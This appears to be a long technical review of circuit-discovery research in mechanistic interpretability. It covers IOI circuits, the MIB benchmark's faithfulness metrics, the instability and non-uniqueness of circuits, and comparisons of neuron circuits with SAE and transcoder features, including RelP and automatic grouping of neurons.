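The circuit is faithful, with a score of 3.6 / 4.0 = 0.9, but it is incomplete because it lacks the model's backup for M. Removing M from both leaves a gap of 3.2 between them, while removing two or three of the nodes leaves both at 0.

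GPT-2 small has such backups. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to their circuit, which recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Removing random sets of heads, or all heads of one type, from both the circuit and the model left only small gaps between the two. But when the researchers searched for sets that made the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole logit difference, so the circuit was still incomplete.

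Judging by faithfulness alone, one would have chosen a worse explanation. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that *lower* the right name's score, came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, while the full circuit was 0.46 away. But when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole types of head, the simpler circuit was much less complete.

### Which search method works best?

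MIB, short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares search methods in four language models on IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours and school science questions. (A separate track tests whether methods can locate a single concept.) To avoid depending on one circuit size, Mueller and colleagues build circuits with between 0.1% and 100% of the edges and summarise the faithfulness curve with two areas:

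$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk,$$

where $C_k$ is the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards circuits that do the task well. It can exceed 1, because leaving out components that hurt performance can make a circuit better than the model. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how closely circuits match the model, for better or worse, and 0 is a perfect score.

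If circuits recovered nothing until they contained half the edges, and then improved linearly, CMD would be 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Random circuits in the benchmark score between 0.68 and 0.75.

Both areas depend mostly on large circuits. Circuits smaller than 2% that recovered nothing would add only about 0.02 to CMD, because those sizes cover so little of the range. In GPT-2 small, 2% is about 650 edges, and a person would struggle to interpret a circuit larger than that.

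The table shows CMD for some of the methods. For the last column, Mueller and colleagues trained a model to implement a known IOI circuit and measured how well each method's scores separate the true edges from the others.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen 2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 | Easy science, Llama 3.1 | Known circuit (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | 0.28 |
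| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients on nodes | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.44 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG-inputs does best overall. Its lead on CMD is small, with a simple average of 0.07 over all 11 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.08 for plain EAP. Its lead on CPR is much clearer. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists CPR results that average 1.56 for EAP-IG-inputs and 0.93 for plain EAP.

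Node-level circuits do poorly on CMD largely because of how the benchmark measures size. Including a node counts as including all of its outgoing edges, and an attention head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has 409 of them. A circuit limited to 1% of the model's edges can have only 325, so it can't include even one such head. An edge-level circuit can include just the few edges that matter. But node-level circuits had the highest CPR on the multiple-choice task in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1.

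More surprisingly, exact patching doesn't always score best, even though the other attribution methods only approximate it. One reason is that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is so slow. It also tests each edge alone, which can poorly predict the effect of removing many edges together. In the invented model, patching M alone lowers the logit difference by only 0.8, because B compensates, and patching B alone lowers it by only 0.4. Both look unimportant, but the model fails when both are missing.

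These reasons may not fully explain the results. The learned mask evaluates edges jointly, but it didn't come first either. Exact patching also had an AUROC of 0.28 on the known circuit, so it tended to rank the true edges below the others. Noise from a small sample would push the score towards 0.5, not below it.

### Averaging scores and dropping unstable edges

The 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop held a competition based on MIB. Three teams entered the circuit track, and two of their approaches were meant to make the edge scores less noisy.

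Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores from EAP, its two versions with integrated gradients, and a learned mask that started from the EAP-IG-inputs scores. They tested this average on three of the 11 pairs of model and task, all with small models. CPR rose from 1.85 with EAP-IG-inputs alone to 2.43 with the average for IOI in GPT-2, from 1.63 to 1.88 for IOI in Qwen 2.5, and from 1.16 to 1.19 for multiple choice in Qwen 2.5. Averaging can help for the same reason as with probes, but in GPT-2 the mask alone reached 2.37, so most of the gain there did not require averaging.

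Nikankin and colleagues found that some edges help the right answer on some prompts and hurt it on others. They drew repeated samples of the training data and dropped the edges whose average score changed sign from sample to sample. They also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for edges with positive scores and replaced the usual greedy selection with an optimisation program.

Their circuits had a higher CPR than those from EAP-IG-inputs in seven of nine comparisons. CMD was better in three, worse in three and equal in three. The worst result was for multiple choice in Llama 3.1, where CMD rose from 0.14 to 0.45. Since the method combines three changes, its overall scores don't show how much the sign test contributed. Arad and colleagues consider both approaches promising but neither clearly better.

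### The score depends on the ablation

Each of these comparisons uses only one method of removing the excluded edges. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested several methods on the IOI circuit in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. The original score of 87% came from replacing whole nodes with their average activation at particular positions in the sentence. Removing individual edges instead raised the typical score well above 100%. Scores were lower when the replacement values came from a single counterfactual sentence rather than an average, and when nodes or edges were removed at every position rather than at particular ones. Some combinations gave scores below 0%.

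A circuit's score even depends on whether we average over prompts before or after dividing by the model's result. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3.5 and 0.3. If we average first, the circuit recovers 1.9 / 2.05, or 93%. If we divide first, we get 88% and 300%, which average to 194%. Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

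*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) shows that such extreme scores mostly come from dividing by a number close to zero. On the second prompt above, for example, the circuit misses the model's logit difference by only 0.2. These outliers are therefore weak evidence that a circuit fails on particular prompts.

The choice of ablation is harder to dismiss, because it partly determines what the circuit has to do. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its workings are known. It calculates what share of the characters so far are "x", which requires their position in the text. One edge carries that position, which is the same whatever the characters are. Replacing the edge's value with its value on another input therefore changes nothing, and the edge doesn't count as part of the circuit. If researchers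 replace the value with zero instead, the model breaks, so the edge does count.

An earlier study tested three search algorithms that ablated activations using values from other inputs, but it compared their results with the circuit for zero ablation, so the algorithms seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues made the algorithms work with edges and compared the results with the circuit for the ablation they used, all three were perfect. Two teams can therefore find different circuits because their ablations test different things. For IOI, zero ablation also tests how the model predicts that a name should come next, while using average activations tests only how it determines which name.

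### Do published circuits pass statistical tests?

A faithfulness score doesn't say how good is good enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideals into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the model as the other way round. The test allows a deviation of 10 percentage points from one half.
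- **Independence.** Once the circuit is removed, how well the rest of the model does on a prompt should be unrelated to how well the full model does.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that researchers have added to it.

They applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from compiled transformers and passed all three tests. Two more came from very small models. The one for continuing repeated text passed independence and minimality, and the one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The IOI circuit failed all three tests, as did a circuit for predicting a later year in phrases such as "from the year 1973 to the year 19".

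A circuit that always scored 1% below the model would fail the equivalence test, so a failure can reflect a small difference. Passing the equivalence or independence test only means that the test found no clear violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these two tests miss a real violation.

They therefore also compared the circuits with random ones. The IOI circuit was more faithful than random circuits containing as much as 90% of the model. It is also larger than necessary, because they could remove about 20% of its edges with little effect on faithfulness. They could remove about half of the edges from the circuit that predicts years.

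### Searching again with new prompts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeated the search, which none of these tests does. They drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts and ran EAP-IG on each, for IOI, subject–verb agreement and the year task, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. The circuits had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap would share about 72% of their edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the overlap is at least 0.8.

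Part of the instability comes from the model itself, because an edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was often about half the average effect. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. Using more prompts should reduce the resulting error, to about 3% with 1,000 prompts if the standard deviation equals the average. But a circuit includes only edges that score above some cutoff, so even a 3% error can change which of two edges with similar scores is included.

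New datasets and reworded prompts gave more stable circuits, with overlaps of 0.79 and 0.80. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers did not reword the prompts for subject–verb agreement. The repeated and missing prompts in each bootstrap sample also add noise.

Changing the method's settings had larger effects. For the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one choice of settings gave a circuit of 28 edges and another gave a circuit of 10. The two circuits shared only three edges. Each circuit gave a different answer from the full model on about 20% of prompts, so neither was clearly better.

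The results for IOI in the same model are less informative because those circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. There is little reason to expect such poor circuits to agree with each other. Two of the settings did select the same six edges. This circuit disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts with one type of ablation and 82% with another, which again shows how much the score depends on the ablation.

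#### Reducing the noise

Wu and colleagues trace some of the instability to the way integrated gradients weight each step. The method multiplies the average gradient by the activation's total change, as if the activation changed at a constant rate. Their alternative, *conductance*, weights the gradient at each step by how much the activation changes during that step:

$$\text{IG} = \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}(x^k), \qquad \text{conductance} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}(x^k)\,(a^{k+1} - a^k),$$

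where $x^0, \dots, x^K$ are evenly spaced points between the two inputs and $a^k$ is the activation at $x^k$.

Suppose one activation stays at 0 for the first half of the path, then rises steadily to 2, and adds its square to the logit difference. Its true effect is 4. With many small steps, conductance gives 4, but integrated gradients give only 2 because they average the gradient over the whole path, including the half where the activation doesn't change. A second activation rises steadily from 0 to 1 and adds three times its value, so its true effect is 3, which both methods give. Integrated gradients therefore wrongly rank the second activation above the first.

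Wu and colleagues tested whether this helps in practice by drawing four separate sets of 1,000 prompts and comparing the circuits found from each. The circuits found with conductance overlapped with one another at least as much as those found with EAP-IG, and often more, and were about equally faithful.

#### Different wording, different circuits

Better scores can't remove instability that comes from the model using different edges for different sentences. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences about subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with substantial overlap inside each group and almost no edges shared between them. Circuits for IOI and the year task also depended on the template.

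This seems to conflict with the overlap of 0.80 for reworded prompts. A possible explanation is that Méloux and colleagues averaged the scores over whole datasets. If the mix of sentences stays similar, the average can be stable even though it combines several circuits and no single sentence uses all of them.

A circuit found from one kind of sentence may also fail on another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used EAP to find a circuit in GPT-2 from IOI sentences with two people. The circuit was already poor on that kind of sentence, with a faithfulness of only 0.07, and its faithfulness fell to −0.62 on sentences with three people.

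One remedy, described in *Certified Circuits* (2026), is to repeat the search on many randomly reduced versions of the dataset and keep only the components that appear often enough. In image classifiers, 40 runs with different seeds gave very similar circuits. The method is designed to produce this similarity, and the result doesn't show that another type of ablation would select the same components.

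Even when circuits share edges, those edges may not do the same thing. *Explanation Multiplicity* varied the ablation, prompts, metric and other choices used to find circuits for one task in GPT-2 small. The resulting circuits were more stable than random ones of the same size (an instability of 0.27 compared with 0.42), but their functional agreement was close to chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.01, where 0 is chance level).

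### Many perfect circuits for one behaviour

Even with unlimited data and no noise, there may be no single correct circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every circuit that could be made by deleting neurons and connections, and 85 of these circuits still gave the right answer every time.

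The researchers also found an average of 536 ways to interpret each circuit by reading every neuron as a logic gate. For example, a neuron's activation might be 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 1 when both are 1. The neuron is an OR gate if we call it "on" above 0.25, but an AND gate if we call it "on" above 0.75.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

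These counts overstate the disagreement. They include both a working circuit and the same circuit with a harmless extra connection, although nobody would see the two as rival explanations. The circuits also only had to give the right output, and a test of completeness would probably rule out many of them.

A stricter test did not solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues also started from two different algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate results. A match counted as perfect only if replacing those neurons' activations with values from another input changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches in the same network, with some for each algorithm. Nobody can check every circuit in a language model, so we don't know how often several explanations fit equally well there. Language models have far more components,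 but they also use them for many more tasks.

### Can a circuit explain a behaviour if it isn't unique?

Whether different circuits for the same task conflict depends on how they differ. In the invented model, the circuit D, S and B has a faithfulness of 0.8, so two different circuits both do the task fairly well. Neither is false, but a complete explanation would include both movers and say when each one acts. Circuits that differ only in a few weak edges may also describe the same steps. Two circuits conflict only when they imply different computations, as the two algorithms for XOR do.

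Méloux and colleagues consider the view that conflicting explanations are acceptable as long as they are useful for prediction or control. They point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. The comparison is imperfect because two circuits that have matched on every test so far may still differ on the next one, so researchers can look for an intervention that distinguishes them.

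The IOI circuit led to a successful prediction. If the model detects which name is repeated, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives something away. The model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% for ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence wasn't enough to cause the errors. The prediction depends on the steps in the explanation, not on the exact list of 26 heads, so it could hold even if researchers disagreed about some of the heads. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

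Control is more demanding, because an intervention has to act on particular edges. Wu and colleagues took a circuit that promotes plural verbs in one sentence and patched it in another, and the model then favoured singular verbs.

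## Are circuits made of neurons larger than circuits made of sparse autoencoder features?

The circuits for indirect objects consist of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and one MLP block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons. Researchers need smaller units to explain what happens inside a block, but a circuit with thousands of them is no easier to understand. The apparent size of neuron circuits was therefore a major reason to prefer learned features.

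### The case for learned features

The main evidence comes from *Sparse Feature Circuits* by Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024). They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M and looked for circuits for four kinds of subject–verb agreement, using sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars". They scored each feature with integrated gradients and kept those above a cutoff. Fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the model's preference for the correct verb. When they searched for neurons in the same way, they needed about 1,500 to recover half of it.

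Part of this difference comes from how Marks and colleagues counted nodes. Their SAEs missed 1 to 15% of the variance, and they put the missing part back into the model as an *error node*, which counts as one node even though it is a whole vector. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison with neurons unfair. Without the error nodes for the residual stream, the SAE circuits did much worse.

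The paper also uses "neuron" in the broad sense, so its baseline appears to consist of hidden dimensions rather than MLP neurons.

Features were also useful for editing a classifier. Marks and colleagues trained one to distinguish professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. They read the 67 features in its circuit, judged 55 to be irrelevant to the profession and removed them. On balanced data, accuracy rose from 62% to 88.5%, and the classifier's answers were no longer closely related to gender. They gave up on doing this with neurons because they could interpret almost none of them.

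### How an attribution graph is built

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced another way to build circuits from learned features in *Circuit Tracing*. They used *cross-layer transcoders*. A feature in an ordinary transcoder helps to reproduce the output of only one MLP block, but in the cross-layer version it can also contribute to the outputs of all later blocks. The result is an *attribution graph*, which describes the model's computation on a single prompt. Researchers build it in four steps:

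1. They run the model on the prompt and record the active features, the attention patterns and the factors used for normalisation.
2. They replace the MLP blocks with the transcoder and hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed. Error nodes add whatever the transcoder gets wrong, so this *local replacement model* has the same output as the original on this prompt.
3. They calculate the direct effect of each feature, error node and input token on every later feature and on the output logits.
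4. They remove the nodes and edges that contribute little.

The third step is simple because everything between two features is now linear. If a source feature has activation $a_s$ and direction $d_s$, and the target has encoder weights $w_t$, the edge between them is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,(w_t \cdot J d_s),$$

where $J$ is the fixed linear map from the source to the target. (A cross-layer feature has one direction for each layer it writes to, and their effects add up.)

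Suppose a feature for Texas receives a total input of 4.0, made up of 2.5 from a "Dallas" feature, 0.9 from a "state" feature and 0.6 from error nodes. The graph can trace the first two contributions further back, but error nodes have no incoming edges, so 15% of the feature's input remains unexplained. The graph also treats attention patterns as fixed, so it can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the question, but not why a head attended to "Dallas".

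### Choosing a different kind of neuron

Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B. For each of the four tasks, they used 300 pairs of singular and plural sentence openings to find a circuit and another 40 pairs to test it. The SAEs came from Llama Scope, a public collection, and had eight times as many features as the model has hidden dimensions.

They built circuits from one kind of unit at a time, keeping the units with the highest scores and setting each of the others to its average value. When they tested MLP neurons, the attention heads therefore still ran on the remaining neurons' output. They counted a unit separately at each position in the sentence, so a neuron that matters at three words counts as three nodes.

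The hundredfold difference in size between circuits of MLP neurons and circuits of the MLP's output coordinates comes from this test, with integrated gradients as the attribution method. Each of Llama's MLP blocks has 14,336 neurons and only 4,096 output coordinates, so the neuron circuits aren't smaller because there are fewer neurons to choose from.

A likely reason is that each neuron writes to many output coordinates at once. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 and writes in the direction (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5). Its contribution is (1, −1, 1, −1). A circuit of neurons can keep this contribution with one node, while a circuit of output coordinates needs all four. Each coordinate also contains contributions from other neurons. In Llama, the contribution can be spread over thousands of coordinates. The attribution scores fit this explanation, because MLP neurons had more extreme scores,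 so a few neurons could account for more of the total.

The new choice of neuron removed most of the gap, but with integrated gradients SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits.

### How RelP assigns credit

To close the remaining gap, Arora and colleagues changed the attribution method. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, describe a method that replaces the ordinary gradient with one from a simplified model. RelP is short for relevance patching. It runs the original model as usual, but changes four operations when it works backwards from the output:

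1. **Activation function.** Llama uses SiLU, which multiplies its input $x$ by a factor $\sigma(x)$ between 0 and 1. RelP treats that factor as a constant. If $x = 2$, the factor is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The ordinary gradient is 1.09, so multiplying it by the input gives 2.18, which is too high. With the factor fixed, the result is 1.76.
2. **Normalisation.** The model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, and RelP holds this divisor constant.
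3. **Attention.** RelP holds the attention pattern constant, so a head only copies information.
4. **Gated multiplication.** Llama's MLP blocks multiply two numbers for each neuron. If these are 3 and 4, the output is 12, but multiplying each input by its gradient gives 12 for both, or 24 in total. The *half rule* divides both by two.

Without the half rule, the credit would double every time a path went through an MLP block, and a path through five blocks would count 32 times. With all four rules, the score of a neuron $v$ is

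$$\text{score}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{fixed}}}{\partial v}(x),$$

where $x$ is the original sentence, $x'$ is its counterfactual and $m_{\text{fixed}}$ is the logit difference in the simplified model. This takes one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in this study. The simplified model only provides the scores, and Arora and colleagues tested the resulting circuits in the original one.

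RelP can approximate exact patching much better than ordinary attribution patching does. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods' estimates with the exact effects of patching MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, using 100 prompts that test indirect object identification. The correlation with the exact effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs, perhaps because RelP doesn't account for how a component changes later heads' attention patterns.

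With RelP, a circuit of MLP neurons in Llama was about as small as one made of SAE features. About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly faithful circuit, and removing them eliminated almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb. RelP also slightly improved the circuits from SAEs trained on MLP outputs, but not those from SAEs trained on the residual stream.

The table separates the effect of the attribution method from that of the kind of neuron.

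| Study | Model | Neurons | Attribution | Circuit size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Pythia-70M | hidden dimensions | integrated gradients | about 1,500 for half of the performance, under 100 SAE nodes for most of it |
| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | Pythia-70M | hidden dimensions | RelP | still about 1,500 for half, about 100 SAE features for most |
| Arora and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | MLP neurons | integrated gradients | about 100 times smaller than with MLP outputs, somewhat larger than with SAE features |
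| Arora and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | MLP neurons | RelP | about 200, similar to SAE features |

RelP alone did not close the gap in Pythia, so most of the improvement in Llama probably comes from using MLP neurons. However, the models differ, and the Pythia circuits combine several kinds of component, so the node counts aren't directly comparable.

RelP is also not clearly better than plain edge attribution patching for larger units. Arora and colleagues report an average circuit-model distance of 0.08 for both methods on MIB's tasks in Llama 3.1, where the units are attention heads and MLP blocks.

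MLP neurons still gave much smaller circuits than MLP outputs when the researchers searched without counterfactual sentences or replaced the excluded activations with zero. The factor of about 100 also appeared in Gemma 2 2B, with SAEs from a different collection. The paper describes neurons in the Gemma models as "competitive" with SAE features, which is weaker than saying the circuits are equally small.

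### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues then asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to connect Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin. Anthropic's researchers had used the same kind of question to study Claude 3.5 Haiku with cross-layer transcoders.

This time, the method explained the sum of the five highest logits and kept the 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of that sum. Of these, the researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups.

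| Group | Neurons | What some of the descriptions mention |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | mostly Houston, various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | – |
| Say a capital | 4 | the word "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | words ending in "un" |

They steered each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of a different state, as we would expect if those neurons carry the intermediate step.

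The groups match Anthropic's categories, although the model and the units are different. The researchers knew the categories when they sorted the neurons, which makes the match less surprising. They also chose a multiplier for each group and did not report the effect of steering random groups of the same size. The diagram shows only 23 neurons, 9% of those traced, so it leaves out most of the circuit.

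Before the sorting, the researchers also excluded by hand 12 neurons that appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many positions, because they considered these neurons uninformative about the specific task. Excluding them makes the circuit easier to read, but a neuron that is always active may still be necessary for the right answer.

A test with a single neuron depends less on these choices. Neuron 8079 in layer 23 had the highest score in the "say a capital" group. Across 50 questions about different cities, changing its activation to between zero and twice its original value could usually switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

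### A small circuit can still be hard to read

Agreement, state capitals and two-digit addition are simple tasks with short answers, and the agreement sentences follow four templates. A circuit for writing an essay or planning an attack on a computer network could need far more neurons or features, and nobody knows whether neurons would still do as well.

Even for these tasks, the circuits are too large for a person to understand, and the number of edges is a bigger problem than the number of neurons. When Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons for agreement and removed edges instead, they had to keep about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness.

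Circuits made of SAE features have this problem too. Marks and colleagues raised their cutoff to get a circuit small enough to label by hand. It had 86 nodes, but its faithfulness was only 0.21.

A neuron's description may also miss its role in the circuit. The neuron in layer 19 that responds to chemical production and French verbs is among the top neurons for subject-verb agreement in sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". Arora and colleagues also looked for neurons that contribute to the answer only when it ends in a certain digit, and for each of the ten digits they found at least one with an AUROC of 0.9 or better. The neuron for answers ending in 7 had a description about years and US presidents.

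The digit neurons could have been found by chance, given how many neurons there are. The researchers therefore searched for neurons that track the sum's remainder after division by each number from 2 to 9. They found almost none, apart from one for odd and even sums and one for multiples of 5. This makes it unlikely that the digit neurons are chance findings, but nobody would have identified them from their descriptions.

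### What transcoders may still offer

The main comparison used SAEs, so it doesn't show that neuron circuits are as small as those from cross-layer transcoders. A transcoder feature that writes to many layers could replace a chain of neurons that pass on the same information. Arora and colleagues point out that the original work on attribution graphs never tested its tracing method on neurons. It only reported a comparison in which neurons were selected by their activations.

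Another advantage of transcoders is that they are widely used. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, and the public library *circuit-tracer* lets others compute the graphs and intervene on features. Neurons, by contrast, need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. Researchers can also trace them at any stage of a model's training without fitting a new dictionary.

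A well-studied task allows a more direct comparison. Hanna and colleagues had previously found MLP neurons in GPT-2 small that help complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" by suppressing years before 1711 and promoting later ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a cross-layer transcoder for the same model with 589,824 features, 16 times the number of MLP neurons. The transcoder's token accuracy was 59%, which presumably means that GPT-2's top prediction stayed the same on 59% of tokens when the transcoder replaced every MLP block.

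The graph contained features that promote larger numbers, and the researchers found them without the laborious experiments of the earlier study. But the overall result was "somewhat less clean". One of the most influential features promoted years above about 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another contributed only when the starting year was 11. A third promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

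This is weak evidence against transcoders. Goodfire selected features using a single prompt, whereas Hanna and colleagues combined many, which may have filtered out irrelevant neurons. Goodfire also hand-picked the features it shows and measured each feature's effect on the output in isolation. The study doesn't compare circuit sizes, but it suggests that a transcoder can divide a computation into narrower cases than the neurons do.

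### Grouping neurons automatically

If a circuit has hundreds of neurons, putting similar ones together could make it readable. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automate the sorting that the Texas example required. For each neuron and prompt, their system makes two lists. One gives each input token's contribution to the neuron's activation, and the other gives the neuron's contribution to each of the top output logits. The system then compares two neurons by the cosine similarity of their input lists, $p$, and of their output lists, $q$:

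$$S = \frac{2pq}{p + q}, \quad \text{with negative values of } p \text{ and } q \text{ set to zero.}$$

If two neurons respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions, $q$ is negative and $S$ is zero, so the system tends to put them in different groups. Steering them as one group would partly cancel their effects. The system averages the similarities over prompts and sorts the neurons into groups. An explainer then describes each group's inputs and outputs, and a simulator scores the descriptions.

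On eight hand-made groups from the Texas circuit, automatic descriptions of the inputs scored 0.77 on average, and an expert's scored 0.78. For the outputs, the automatic descriptions scored 0.81 and the expert's 0.65. However, the system used the same score to pick the best of its 20 attempts.

When the researchers ran the whole system on the questions about capitals, it again found groups that affected Llama's answers in the expected way. Llama normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting a group labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Setting most of the other groups to zero had little effect. The paper says that this needed no human involvement, but the researchers still chose the number of groups, which was 64 here and 20 in another experiment.

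In the other experiment, Llama gave dangerous advice about taking pills in 28% of its answers to one prompt. Silencing a group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the rate to 88%, as the label would suggest. But silencing one labelled "medication safety deflection" lowered it to 0%, so the labels still need to be tested by intervention.

### Models trained with sparse weights

Researchers can also change the model instead of the units. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trains transformers in which most weights are zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so there are fewer edges to follow, and edges are the larger part of the problem in Llama. But this requires training a new model, whose circuits may differ from those of an existing model that does the same task.

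Ordinary models may also be becoming easier to trace. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated MLP blocks let a network store more concepts while keeping its activations sparse. Many newer models also use a *mixture of experts*, which sends each token through only some of the MLP blocks. The paper offers these designs as a possible reason for its small circuits but doesn't test this by comparing models with and without them.

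## Why can a unit that predicts a behaviour fail to change it?

Suppose a model's output is always twice the activation of unit 1, and unit 2 has the same activation as unit 1 on every input. A probe that reads only unit 2 will predict the output perfectly, because the output rises by 2 whenever unit 2 rises by 1. But if a researcher raises unit 2 and leaves unit 1 alone, the output won't change.

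Researchers usually choose SAE features by how their activations vary with a behaviour, then use those features to steer the model or ablate them. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) examines when this variation can predict the effect of steering or ablation.

### What observed activations leave open

The data in the example fit the rule "twice unit 1", but they fit "twice unit 2" and "unit 1 plus unit 2" just as well. In fact, they fit every function of the form

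$$F_t(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 + t\,(x_2 - x_1),$$

because $x_2 - x_1$ is zero on every input. Raising unit 2 by 1 changes the output by $t$, which could be any number, positive or negative. More inputs of the same kind won't help. A correlation, a difference of means and a probe's weight all depend only on the observed activations and outputs, so none of them can reveal $t$.

Guo and colleagues prove a general version. Ordinary inputs vary a model's activations only in certain directions. If an edit moves the activations in any other direction, the observations are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. The proof assumes that researchers know nothing else about the function, but with a language model they have the weights, so they can calculate a gradient or simply make the edit.

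In the paper's experiments, more than 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside the observed directions. This is largely because each group of comparable prompts had at most eleven members, and eleven points can differ in at most ten independent directions. A larger sample would cover more of the space, so the figure is weak evidence about what unlimited data would leave undetermined.

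### Three reasons for the gap

For a given edit, Guo and colleagues compare two numbers. One is the change that the probe predicts, $\rho$, which is the probe's slope times the average change in its reading. The other is the first-order effect,

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}[\Delta \cdot \nabla F],$$

where $\Delta$ is the edit to the activations and $\nabla F$ is the gradient of the output. Attribution patching uses the same kind of estimate to find circuits.

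Let $\bar u$ be the average edit and $\gamma$ the average gradient. Let $v$ be the change in *all* the activations that normally accompanies such a change in the probe's reading. The gap then splits exactly into three terms:

$$\rho - \alpha = \underbrace{(\rho - v\cdot\gamma)}_{s} + \underbrace{(v\cdot\gamma - \bar u\cdot\gamma)}_{c} - \underbrace{(\alpha - \bar u\cdot\gamma)}_{e}.$$

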